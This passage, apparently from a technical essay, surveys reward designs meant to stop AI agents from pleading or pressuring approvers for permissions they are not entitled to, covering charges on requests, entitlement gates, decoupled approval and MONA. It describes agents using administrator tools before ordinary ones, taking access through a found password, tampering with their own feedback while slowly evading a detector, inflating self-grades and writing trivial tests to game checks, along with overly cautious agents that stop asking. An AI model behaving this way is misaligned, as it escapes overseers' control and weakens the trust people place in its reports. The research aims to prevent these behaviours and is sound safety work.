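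A developer might instead penalize access whenever the slow form would have sufficed. But this penalty doesn't depend on whether the agent was entitled to the access. An agent from another department may have no right to the database even if it has no other way to finish the repair. If it can tell when the form will fail, it can press for access only in those cases and avoid the penalty.

Rising charges penalize repeated requests more than the first. Suppose the training reward deducts 0.10 for the first request, 0.20 for the second and 0.40 for the third. In an episode where the agent is not entitled to access, each persuasive request is worth 0.24 before the charge, so the agent would plead up to twice and then stop. It would win access in 84% of cases, compared with 60% if it could ask only once. Rising charges suit approvers that sometimes refuse honest requests by mistake, but the first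 charge still has to be high enough to deter pleading.

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) penalizes robots in training only for questions beyond a set number. Robots allowed more questions without penalty completed more tasks but also asked more questions.

Developers who don't know the right charge can set a limit on the average number of requests per episode and let the training program find the charge. The program then maximizes

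average outcome reward − λ × (average requests per episode − limit).

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the charge. After each batch of episodes, the program raises λ if the agent exceeded the limit and lowers λ, though never below zero, if the agent stayed under it.

Suppose half of the billing episodes are entitled, and the agent makes at most one request in each. With a limit of 0.5 requests per episode, λ rises until it passes 0.24, where the agent stops making persuasive requests in unentitled episodes and meets the limit. With a limit of 0.6, λ settles at about 0.24, and the agent still makes them in a fifth of unentitled episodes. A limit of 0.4 is too strict, because it raises λ to about 0.76, where plain requests no longer increase the agent's reward and the agent makes persuasive ones in only four-fifths of entitled episodes. The limit therefore has to match the share of entitled episodes,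 which developers can know only for tasks they have labeled.

### A charge that the agent gets back

Some penalties have no effect on which behaviour is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999 for potential-based reward shaping, a way to add intermediate rewards that can speed up learning. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

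γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which determines how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel when we add up the episode, leaving Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the last state always has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(first state), whatever the agent does in between. Every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. With γ below 1, the discounted sum cancels in the same way.

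A charge for asking can take this form by accident. Suppose a developer gives every state after a request a potential of −0.40, and every other state, including the end of the episode, a potential of 0. The agent loses 0.40 when it asks and gets it back when the episode ends. A persuasive unentitled request still earns 0.74 in total, so the charge may slow learning but doesn't change the best policy. A charge meant to discourage requests therefore must not be refunded. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping reward not derived from a potential in this way changes the best policy in at least some environments.

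LOGIGEN, the system that generates training tasks with rules built into their databases, combines both kinds of reward. Zeng and colleagues penalize only drops in its progress score, so an agent that damages a record and then repairs it permanently loses some reward. The score acts as a potential, so the agent would get that reward back if they also rewarded increases.

A rejected write leaves the progress score unchanged, so forbidden writes need a separate penalty. Zeng and colleagues add this penalty to that turn's advantage after GRPO has compared the attempts, so it doesn't cancel out even if every attempt in the group breaks the same rule. The penalty applies only to refused actions, but it doesn't reward persuasion here because arguments can't change whether the database rejects a write. In their comparison, training with these step-by-step penalties beat ordinary GRPO, especially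 for the smaller model, but they didn't separate the effect of the penalty for violations from that of the penalty for lost progress.

### Penalizing unnecessary privilege

The most detailed experiment on training agents to use fewer permissions has no approver. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built ToolPrivBench, which has 544 simulated tasks in eight areas such as coding, healthcare and government. For each task, the agent has three tools with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones, such as administrator rights. Any of the six can complete the task, but each ordinary tool returns a temporary error the first time the agent calls it, while the higher-privilege tools work immediately. The agent has up to five turns, and it commits a violation if it uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

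In one task, the agent had to enroll a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, tried the normal enrollment tool and got a temporary error. It then switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the normal checks, without retrying or using either of the other two ordinary tools.

Six of the eleven models tested committed violations in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors greatly increased the use of higher-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 chose such a tool first in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

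Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on a test of harmful tasks from 21.6% to 85.8%, but the model's rate of over-privileged tool use also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Prompting models to prefer lower privileges and retry after errors helped more, but the effect weakened once the ordinary tools began to fail.

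Yang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen models to avoid unnecessary privileges. The models first imitated 1,994 example conversations and then practised with GRPO. The main part of the reward was:

| What the agent did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completed the task with ordinary tools alone | 1 |
| Used a higher-privilege tool after trying all the ordinary ones | 0.3 |
| Used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the ordinary ones | −1 |
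| Anything else, such as failing without escalating | 0.1 |

Smaller adjustments discouraged long or inefficient attempts. An agent that escalated too early received −1 even if it completed the task, so success gained that way earned no reward.

After training, Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged use fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The model kept nearly all of its general ability. Its score went from 81.6% to 81.3% on a test of general knowledge and from 96.0% to 95.0% on school mathematics, and barely changed on a test of tool choice, at 79.5%. The drop in over-privileged use came from imitation and reinforcement learning together. Reinforcement learning alone failed with a related model, whose rewards collapsed to near zero.

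The experiment shows that training can make an agent more patient with ordinary tools. It can't show whether the agent would plead less, because the higher-privilege tools were already available and the agent had nobody to persuade. An agent could learn to leave an administrator's tool alone and still argue hard for permissions it has to request.

ToolPrivBench also does not measure whether agents escalate when they should. The ordinary tools could complete every task, so an agent that never used a higher-privilege tool would get a perfect score. The general tests would not detect this excessive caution either. In the billing example, an overly cautious agent would keep struggling with a form that succeeds only 10% of the time, even though it was entitled to escalate.

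### Privilege budgets

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a more detailed pricing system, intended mainly for deployed agents. An agent starts with a few permissions and can lease others for a limited time, paying by the minute from a budget that refills gradually. In their example, permission to read costs 1 unit a minute, permission to write costs 3, and administrator rights cost 9, before several multipliers are applied.

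The price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of permissions. For example, an agent may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change outside systems. Once it has had two of the three, everything it leases costs three times as much, and the software refuses the third regardless of the budget. Repeated requests, even refused ones, also raise the price. In the illustration, each earlier request adds up to 25% of the base price to the next one, and this surcharge halves every 30 minutes.

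Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the system with a programming agent that has to fix a failing build. It leases read access to find the fault, adds write access for six minutes to repair it, and then gives both back, at a total cost of 93 units. Leasing both for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240. In another example, an attacker's hidden instructions make the agent request one private code repository after another. By the eighth, its total cost has risen from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and it can't afford a ninth. The ban on the forbidden combination, not the rising cost, stops the agent from publishing the code. Both examples come from a short simulation with chosen parameters, so they illustrate the proposal but don't test it.

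The idea dates from 2004, when the scientific advisory group JASON proposed charging US intelligence staff risk tokens for access to documents. In a later scheme, users were expected to save their budgets because running out made an audit more likely. The threat of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so Parkinson and colleagues have the software withdraw all the extra permissions when the budget runs out.

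In a training environment, such a budget would affect outcome reward because an agent that spent too much could lose the access it needed to finish. Developers could also subtract the costs from the reward directly, which Parkinson and colleagues suggest testing. They warn that agents might ignore the costs they are shown, or might do the task less well to keep them low. Persuasion could still matter when a request exceeds the budget, because the agent's owner then decides whether to allow more.

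### Agents that stop asking

The main danger of any charge is that the agent will ask too little, as many models already do. In Pochampally's tests, ten models chose to go ahead in 20% to 59% of the situations where most human annotators would not have, and held back in 19% to 29% of the situations where the annotators would have gone ahead. Most of these models should ask more, and a charge that discouraged all requests would make them ask less.

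Coding agents also ask too little when they lack information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed essential details from programming and database tasks and let agents ask a simulated person for them. On average, four leading models from early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had every detail, but only 4% to 24% when they had to ask for some.

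Trinh and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a bonus of 0.3 for each question that addressed a missing detail and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. With these values, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, even before counting its effect on the task. The model could also earn a reward at the end for the share of missing details it had uncovered. After training, it asked more relevant questions, found more of the missing details and solved more tasks. These gains partly carried over between database and programming tasks, in both directions. A small penalty therefore need not suppress asking if relevant questions earn enough reward.

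The clearest measurement of what a charge suppresses comes from Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. They gave a 36-billion-parameter model vague versions of programming and research tasks and let it question a simulated user who knew the full version. The charge was 0.1 for a question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for one that would require the user to do extra work, such as inspecting code. A bonus of 0.05 rewarded agents that asked only easy questions. In preliminary experiments, they varied the charges and the bonus:

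| Training reward | Questions on average | Good questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charges or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 2.26 |
| Charges only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Charges and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

The charges eliminated nearly all the poor questions, but also 70% of the good ones, even though the agent was not charged for those. The bonus brought back only some of them. The lost questions may not have mattered much. In the main experiments, Sun and colleagues also rewarded the model for following users' preferences, and it did about as well on the tasks as a version trained on task success alone. It also learned when to ask. It went from asking at least one question on 50% of vague programming tasks to doing so on 100%, and it rarely asked when the instructions were precise.

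The simulated user's estimates of effort did not fully match real people's. When 33 programmers worked with the trained agent, it asked questions in 98% of sessions, and they thought the number of questions was about right in 79%. But the agent also asked more questions that required extra work than the untrained version or GPT-5 did. A penalty based on a simulator's judgment of which requests are burdensome can have the same problem.

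These experiments don't establish what would happen when an agent lacks permission rather than a fact. An agent that guesses a missing fact often gets the task wrong, so outcome reward already discourages staying silent, but an agent that acts without permission may complete the task perfectly. No experiment appears to have penalized agents for escalation requests and measured how often they stopped making requests they were entitled to make or acted without permission.

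In the billing example, even a small charge could lead the agent to take access instead of asking for it. Suppose the agent has found a database password in a shared folder, and the password works 70% of the time. In entitled episodes, using the password earns 0.66 and a plain request earns 0.74, so a charge of just over 0.08 makes the password the better choice. The charge has to exceed 0.24 to deter persuasion. In unentitled episodes, the password earns 0.78, more than silence or either kind of request, so no charge on requests would stop the agent from using it.

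Developers therefore also need to remove such routes or penalize their use. With a charge of 0.40 per request, the expected penalty for using the password has to exceed 0.32 to make asking plainly better in entitled episodes. The same penalty makes silence better than using the password in unentitled episodes. If the environment detects only half of the uses, the penalty for each detected use has to exceed 0.64.

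## Separating the grant from the reward

A penalty for asking discourages requests by outweighing the value of the permission, so the right penalty differs from task to task. Developers can instead change how training assigns credit, so that getting permission no longer increases the reward for asking. This could be called "decoupling", but researchers also use that word for decoupled approval, which solves a different problem. In decoupled approval, an overseer scores possible actions, and the training procedure prevents the agent's action from distorting those scores.

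No published training run appears to have separated grants from reward in an environment with permission requests. The billing example can illustrate three ways to do it:

- An entitlement gate counts a success only if the agent was entitled to any access it received.
- A grant-dependent baseline compares attempts that won access only with each other, and does the same for attempts that did not.
- Random grants make the manager's answer independent of what the agent says.

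| Expected credit compared with silence | Ordinary outcome reward | Entitlement gate | Grant-dependent baseline | Random grants (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unentitled, plain request | +0.04 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Unentitled, persuasive request | +0.24 | −0.30 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Entitled, plain request | +0.64 | +0.64 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Entitled, persuasive request | +0.76 | +0.76 | 0 | +0.40 |

### Counting success only after a proper grant

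Under an entitlement gate, an agent from another department earns 0 if it gets write access, even if it then corrects every charge. A persuasive request gets access 60% of the time. In the other 40%, the agent falls back on the slow form, which works half the time, so the expected reward for a persuasive request is 0.20, compared with 0.45 for a plain request and 0.50 for not asking. The gate doesn't change rewards in entitled episodes, so the agent still has a strong reason to ask in those.

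Unlike fixed rules, the gate therefore gives the agent a reason not to make requests that the rules forbid.

Persuasion still adds 0.12 in entitled episodes, so the agent's best choice depends on how sure it is that it is entitled. It does best to stay silent when it puts that chance below 7%, ask plainly between 7% and 68%, and plead above 68%. A flat penalty on every request works worse here because pleading remains more rewarding than plain asking, however unsure the agent is.

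Researchers already use gates for other purposes. *LexiHorizon* (2026) rewards search agents for making more tool calls, but multiplies this bonus by the accuracy reward, so extra searches earn nothing if the answer scores zero for accuracy. *MATCH* (2026) gives credit for the details of a tool call only if the agent chose the right tool. Yang and colleagues' reward for avoiding unnecessary privileges is closer to an entitlement gate, because an agent that escalated too early lost a point even if it finished the task.

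The gate needs a correct label of whether the agent was entitled to access for every episode in which it receives access. The gate is most useful when this label comes too late to decide the request. For example, the agent could talk to a simulated manager who sometimes makes mistakes, and a person could check the note from the head of finance after the episode ends.

Random labeling errors do little harm. If the check wrongly accepts a share e of the improper grants, success with access is worth 0.90 × e in unentitled episodes, and persuasion increases expected reward only when e exceeds 56%. Predictable errors are more dangerous, because the agent can learn which improper grants pass the check. If the labeler, whether a person or a model, reads the agent's messages, the agent can also earn reward by persuading the labeler.

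Developers also have to choose what triggers the gate. If the grant cancels the reward, the agent can't get the reward back by leaving the access unused. If only using the access cancels the reward, an agent that pleads successfully and then files the form anyway earns 0.50, the same as an agent that never asked. That agent would learn not to use improper access, but it would have no reason to stop pleading for it. Either version must also cover access the agent takes without asking, or the password in the shared folder will remain the most rewarding option.

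The gate may also train the agent to distrust permissions that real managers have the right to give. In the unentitled episodes, the agent loses reward after a manager says yes, which creates this risk if the environment's rules are stricter than a real company's.

### Comparing like with like

In policy-gradient training, a baseline is the reward that an attempt has to beat for its actions to become more likely. It normally depends only on the situation before the action. Suppose developers instead score the request against a baseline that depends on the manager's answer, using V1 after a grant and V0 otherwise. The expected credit for a request is then

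p × (V1 − V1) + (1 − p) × (V0 − V0) = 0,

whatever the chance p of a grant. In an unentitled episode, an agent that wins access and succeeds gets a credit of only 0.10, because agents with access succeed 90% of the time anyway. If it wins access and fails, it gets −0.90. These credits average out to zero, so a more persuasive request gains nothing by winning access more often.

Making the baseline depend on the grant deliberately biases the gradient. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) explains when a baseline can safely depend on later events. In its example, Alice plays soccer badly but wins because her new teammate Megan is excellent. A baseline that takes Megan's skill into account gives Alice fairer credit, because nothing Alice did made Megan skilful. But a request helps cause the grant, so a baseline that depends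 on the grant hides a real effect of the request.

Mesnard and colleagues also give a correction that removes the bias by multiplying the baseline by the ratio of the action's original probability to its probability once the later event is known. In an unentitled batch with equal numbers of plain and persuasive requests, this correction would give the persuasive ones an average credit of +0.10 and the plain ones −0.10, the same as an ordinary baseline. Correcting the bias would therefore restore the incentive to persuade.

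A published algorithm for search agents works much like a grant-dependent baseline. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stratified GRPO*, sort attempts at the same question by how many searches the agent made, then compare each attempt only with others in its group. If a share pₖ of the attempts falls in group k and earns an average reward μₖ, the overall average is the sum of pₖ × μₖ. Training can raise it in two ways:

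change in average reward = sum of pₖ × (change in μₖ) + sum of μₖ × (change in pₖ)

Zhu and colleagues proved that comparing attempts within groups keeps only the first sum, with different weights for the groups. If the groups were "access" and "no access", the omitted second sum would be (V1 − V0) × (change in the chance of a grant), which is the incentive to persuade. The agent would still learn to use the database well when it has access and the form well when it doesn't.

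In search, the method raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on seven question-answering tests from 33.3% to 41.6%. But Zhu and colleagues mixed the group comparison with ordinary GRPO, because small groups give noisy estimates. In the billing example, such a mixture would bring back part of the incentive to persuade. Without the mixture, the agent would learn nothing from an attempt that was the only one of eight to gain access, because there would be no other attempt to compare it with.

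The trained agents also made about 2.5 searches per question, compared with about one under ordinary GRPO. The within-group comparison gives no direct credit for moving to a group with more searches, so the ordinary GRPO in the mixture may explain the change. Or learning to search better within each group may have made the agent search more often. Similarly, removing the credit for winning grants would not guarantee that the agent keeps winning them at the same rate.

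The baseline cancels only what the agent gains from being granted access rather than refused. If persuasion also gets the agent longer access or a helpful hint from the manager, its attempts will do better than other attempts with access, and training will still reinforce the persuasion.

The main drawback is that in entitled episodes, a plain request loses its entire 0.64 advantage over silence. Developers would need a separate signal to teach the agent to ask. They could add a small bonus for entitled requests and a small penalty for unentitled ones, much as Trinh and colleagues rewarded relevant questions. This signal would again require entitlement labels, and it must not depend on the manager's answer.

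### Granting at random

If a coin toss decides the manager's answer to any request, a persuasive request has the same 50% chance of approval as a plain one, so persuasion earns no extra reward, even without any label or bias. The environment should toss the coin only once per episode, because otherwise an agent would soon learn to repeat every request until it succeeded.

The agent then learns to ask whenever access would help. An unentitled request earns 0.20 more than staying silent, five times the advantage of a plain request to the original manager. Developers could set the chance of a grant at 80% for entitled requests and 10% for unentitled ones, but this requires labels showing which requests are entitled, and a rule-based approver with those labels would do better.

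Developers could also toss the coin before the episode starts and give or withhold access whether or not the agent asks. The agent would learn to work with and without access, but not to ask for it. These episodes are more useful for measurement than for training. Because access doesn't depend on the agent's actions, the difference in success rates between episodes with and without it is an unbiased estimate of V1 − V0. Developers could use this estimate to find the tasks where the agent would gain most from persuading the approver.

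### Ignoring one effect of an action

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give a more general way to keep a grant from contributing to an agent's reward. They call part of an environment, such as a user's political beliefs, "delicate" if designers can't easily specify a reward for it and an agent can easily manipulate it. Their method scores each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have after a default action. The agent gets credit for all the effects of its action except those that pass through the delicate part.

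In the simplest experiment, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A long path earns 1, while a short path earns 10 but is blocked by a person. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained with the new method takes the long path, because the scoring treats the person as still standing there. If a random action pushes the person into the river, however, this agent takes the short path. Similarly, an agent trained this way would not try to win improper access, but it would use access that a manager gave it by mistake.

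If the default in the billing example is a plain request, a persuasive unentitled request scores 0.54, the same as a plain one. But the scoring uses the manager's usual answer to a plain request even if the agent never made one, so silence also scores 0.54 and the agent again has no reason to ask.

A variation could keep the agent's reason to ask. A program would rewrite each request in plain language, and the manager's answer to the rewritten version would decide whether the agent gets access. In episodes where the agent is entitled to access, any request would earn a reward of 0.74 and silence would earn 0.10, so the agent would learn to ask but gain nothing from pressuring the manager. The program would have to keep only the true facts, because a false claim about the agent's department could still win access if it stayed in the rewritten request.

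Farquhar and colleagues point out that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if its ordinary behaviour doesn't cause the harm anyway. In a simulated recommendation service, their method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, an agent that already pleads by habit may keep pleading after the incentive is removed, as it may under fixed rules.

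### Decoupled approval

Farquhar and colleagues treat decoupled approval as a special case of their method. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, developed it at DeepMind, building on a 2014 proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. They wanted to train agents that can tamper with their own feedback, for example by changing a user's preferences so that the user becomes easier to please. In the policy-gradient version, each step of training works as follows:

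1. The agent's policy produces two independent samples in the current state s: an action a and a query k.
2. The agent carries out a but not k.
3. The overseer scores k according to how good an idea it would be in state s.
4. Training makes k more or less likely, depending on the score.

The update is

change in weights ∝ (score received for k) × ∇ log π(k | s).

Because training ignores all later rewards, the overseer's score for an action has to reflect the action's long-term consequences. The overseer must judge these in advance. *MONA* (2025) notes that playing out the whole episode to compute the score would result in ordinary reinforcement learning again.

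Suppose the true approval for k is δ(s, k), but the action a has tampered with the feedback and added an amount c to whatever score the overseer gives. The expected update is then

E[(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last term splits into two factors because c depends on a, and the policy chose a and k independently. The second factor, E[∇ log π(k | s)], is always zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so a change in the weights that makes some actions more likely must make others less likely by the same total amount. The tampering therefore has no effect on the average update, although it still adds noise to individual updates. In ordinary training, a and k are the same action, so the term doesn't split and training can reinforce tampering.

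The action and the query can easily become correlated over the course of training, even when they are sampled independently at each step. This can happen in the version that Uesato and colleagues made for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. As these estimates change, there are periods when tampering is likely to be both the action and the query, so inflated scores coincide with queries about tampering. The researchers corrected for this by making smaller updates for queries that were more likely to come up. In a test with one good action and one tampering action, the corrected version strongly favoured the good action in 98% of runs, compared with 15% without the correction and none without decoupling.

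### Agents that can move their own score

The main experiments used a 3D environment that *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduced for studying tampering. The environment stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. In the main task, small apples in a room are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The agent gets the highest true reward by collecting the small apples, unlocking the door and then taking the large apple.

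Instead of asking people for approval, Uesato and colleagues used scores from a network that had learned the task with true rewards. This network took no account of tampering, so it didn't penalize the agent for moving the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the agent's feedback was ever off by more than 10. The main policy-gradient results, with other agents for comparison, were:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
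|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The decoupled agent disturbed the blocks no more often than an agent with secure feedback, which had nothing to gain from moving them. But an agent trained on approval of its own actions, without decoupling, already achieved most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. It had no reason to seek out the blocks, because training ignored later rewards, so it tampered with them only when it came across them while collecting apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

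The tampering detector failed even though it had caught all tampering by an agent it had not trained on. The new agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A persuasion detector used as a training penalty could fail in the same way.

Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions. Decoupled agents earned at least 80% of the overseer's own reward in all of them, compared with 35% for agents trained on approval of the actions they took. In a second 3D task, the overseer had learned to avoid tampering, and both kinds of policy-gradient agent tampered in 1% of episodes. So decoupling matters less when the overseer already gives tampering low scores.

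The method began with these experiments, but they are a poor test of whether it works against persuasion. Moving the blocks can shift every later score by the same amount, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't permanently raise the score of one particular action. They also expected tampering to be harder to avoid in tasks that require the agent to talk to its supervisor than in tasks that involve only objects.

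### Arguments that raise their own score

Suppose an overseer scores the billing agent's requests, and its true approval is 0.6 for a plain request and 0.2 for a persuasive one. Decoupling works if a persuasive request raises the overseer's scores for all requests, but fails if it raises only its own score.

| | Score for plain request | Score for persuasive request |
|---|---|---|
| True approval | 0.6 | 0.2 |
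| Ordinary training, persuasive action raises every score by 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Decoupled training, same distortion, half of actions persuasive | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Decoupled training, persuasive text raises only its own score by 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

In the second row, ordinary training reinforces persuasion because the persuasive request receives its own bonus. In the third row, the bonus appears whenever the action taken is persuasive, no matter which request the overseer is scoring, so both scores rise by 0.5 on average and the true gap of 0.4 remains.

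In the last row, the overseer reads the persuasive request to score it. The text influences the overseer even if the agent never sends it, so sampling the action separately makes no difference. Persuasion earns the higher reward whenever the text raises its own score by more than 0.4.

Most arguments for a permission work this way. If the agent writes that the company is losing money every minute and only write access can stop the losses, the overseer becomes more favourable to write access but not to the slow form. Even a general appeal for trust is likely to help a request for access more than a harmless request. Flattery could make the overseer more favourable to everything, but the proof applies exactly only if it raises all scores equally.

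Uesato and colleagues recognised this limit. They call an action "self-aggrandizing" if taking it raises the score for queries about the same action, and they consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. They suggest that decoupling may still work if such actions are rare. Suppose that sending a persuasive message raises the score for persuasive queries by 0.7, but reading such a query has no effect. If the agent sends persuasive messages a share q of the time, persuasive queries score 0.2 + 0.7q on average. Training then discourages persuasion if q is below 57% and encourages it if q is above that, so the result would depend on how often the agent sends persuasive messages at the start. This protection disappears if reading the query is enough to persuade the overseer.

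A simulated overseer also makes decoupling less necessary. Uesato and colleagues compare their method with having a supervisor score each action before the agent carries it out, which they consider impractical with people. Developers can easily do this with a model by copying the overseer before each action and having the copy score it. The action then can't affect its own score by changing the overseer. But the copy still has to read the request, so it could still be swayed by any argument in the text.

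Decoupling therefore needs an overseer that can resist persuasion by the text it scores. Developers could remove the agent's prose from the query, as Anthropic does for Claude Code's classifier, or let the overseer check the agent's claims against company records. These measures also work without decoupling, which adds protection mainly when the same overseer stays in use and earlier messages can change how it scores everything after them.

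### Approval for actions that never happen

Decoupled approval also requires the overseer to judge queries without seeing their results, which Uesato and colleagues expect people to find harder than judging actions the agent has carried out. With a language model, developers have to generate a second message at each step just for scoring.

The method assumes that the overseer's undistorted scores are accurate, but people often approve things they shouldn't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports that study participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe agent requests when they saw a conventional prompt. With a display designed to show the consequences, they approved 29 of 120, but they also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (103 of 120, down from 110). Decoupling can't correct such mistakes, because people make them even without any influence from the agent.

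Later researchers have mostly fitted decoupled approval into broader theories. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) calls it "a particularly pure version" of process-based feedback, which scores individual steps instead of final results. The paper adds that scoring steps keeps training from reinforcing actions for their influence on users, but doesn't stop an agent from influencing them.

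An experiment with language models supports this distinction, although it didn't use independent queries. Africa and Ting (*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, 2025) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to do a task and then grade their own work. When the grade was the reward, the models graded their summaries about 0.92 higher than an outside measure did, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the reward came from the outside measure and ignored the grade, the gap was still about 0.55. On the simpler arithmetic and sentiment tasks, it was close to zero or negative.

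Cutting the link to reward removed the extra inflation, but the models were still overconfident about their summaries. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades for other reasons, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

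## Training each step on an overseer's forecast instead of later success

Most of the drop in tampering in Uesato and colleagues' experiments came from ignoring later rewards, and decoupling added only a little. In 2025, a group at Google DeepMind built a training method on the same idea, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It scores each step by its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. In the billing example, training would reinforce the request for write access only if the overseer thought it worth making, whether or not the repair later succeeded. The "approval" in the method's name is the overseer's forecast, not the manager's decision to grant access.

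### The two objectives

In state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action aᵢ with the highest value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected sum over later steps j of γʲ⁻ⁱ × r(sⱼ, aⱼ),

where r is the reward for a step and γ is the discount factor. *MONA* replaces the sum with a forecast:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The optimization is myopic because it leaves out everything that happens later. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

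This method takes little new code. The agent plays the episode to the end as usual. The training program then cuts the record into single steps, adds the overseer's forecast to each step's reward, and updates the agent as if each step were its own episode. With GRPO, the program would also have to compare a request with other messages the agent could have sent from the same state, instead of comparing whole episodes.

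Suppose the agent asks for write access at step 1, the manager grants it at step 2, and the repair succeeds at step 10.

| Step | What happens | Score in ordinary training | Score in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent asks for write access | Success at step 10 | Forecast for the request |
| 2 | The manager grants it | None (the manager does not learn) | None |
| 3–9 | The agent corrects the charges | Success at step 10 | Forecast for each correction |
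| 10 | The agent submits the repair | Success at step 10 | Success at step 10 |

Suppose the overseer can look up who works in billing. When the agent isn't entitled to access, the overseer scores the slow form 0.50 and a request for access 0.10. When the agent is entitled, it scores the form 0.10 and a request 0.80. Training then discourages unentitled requests and encourages entitled ones, whatever the manager answers. The overseer can also score a pushy request below a plain one. Unlike fixed rules or an entitlement gate, this would give the agent a reason to stop pleading even when it is entitled to access.

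MONA also addresses persuasion that takes several steps. An agent might flatter the manager at step 1 and ask for access only at step 4. If the request succeeds, ordinary training reinforces the flattery too, whereas MONA reinforces it only if the overseer's forecast for that step is good.

Scoring every step would not be enough if training still credited each step with the sum of later scores. A request that wins access leads to a series of competent database corrections. The overseer would score those corrections well, and the sum of their scores would reinforce the request. In MONA's experiments with language models, the ordinary agents received a score at each step and still learned the exploits.

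### What the agent gains by controlling

*MONA* states the difference as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to the ones it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could earn more by controlling that variable. By an earlier result, the diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through the variable, to a reward that counts for that decision.

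For the request in ordinary training, one such path is

a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → … → s₁₀ → r₁₀.

Here, sᵢ already includes the immediate effect of action aᵢ. The manager's grant is part of s₂, which lies on the path, so the agent has an incentive to control it. In MONA, only two rewards count for the request, through the paths a₁ → s₁ → rᴵ₁ and a₁ → s₁ → rᴬ₁. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the immediate state, the immediate reward and the forecast, but not later states or rewards.

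Under the theorem, the agent can still influence the overseer's forecast. If a misleading request makes the overseer expect good results, training reinforces that request. The theorem also covers only incentives, so an agent may still plead out of habit.

### Three test environments

The researchers built three environments in which an early action could make later reward easier to get. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for correctness but did not check how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of Gemini's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They used 649 problems for training, kept 500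 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

After about 500 training steps, the agents in ordinary training had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, one agent tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. These agents earned high rewards in training but did badly on held-out tests. The MONA agents received the same scores, except that the score for the code no longer reinforced the tests. They earned less in training but wrote better code. An easy test helps the agent in the same way as an improper permission, because both make the rest of the task easier and the final check ignores how the agent got them.

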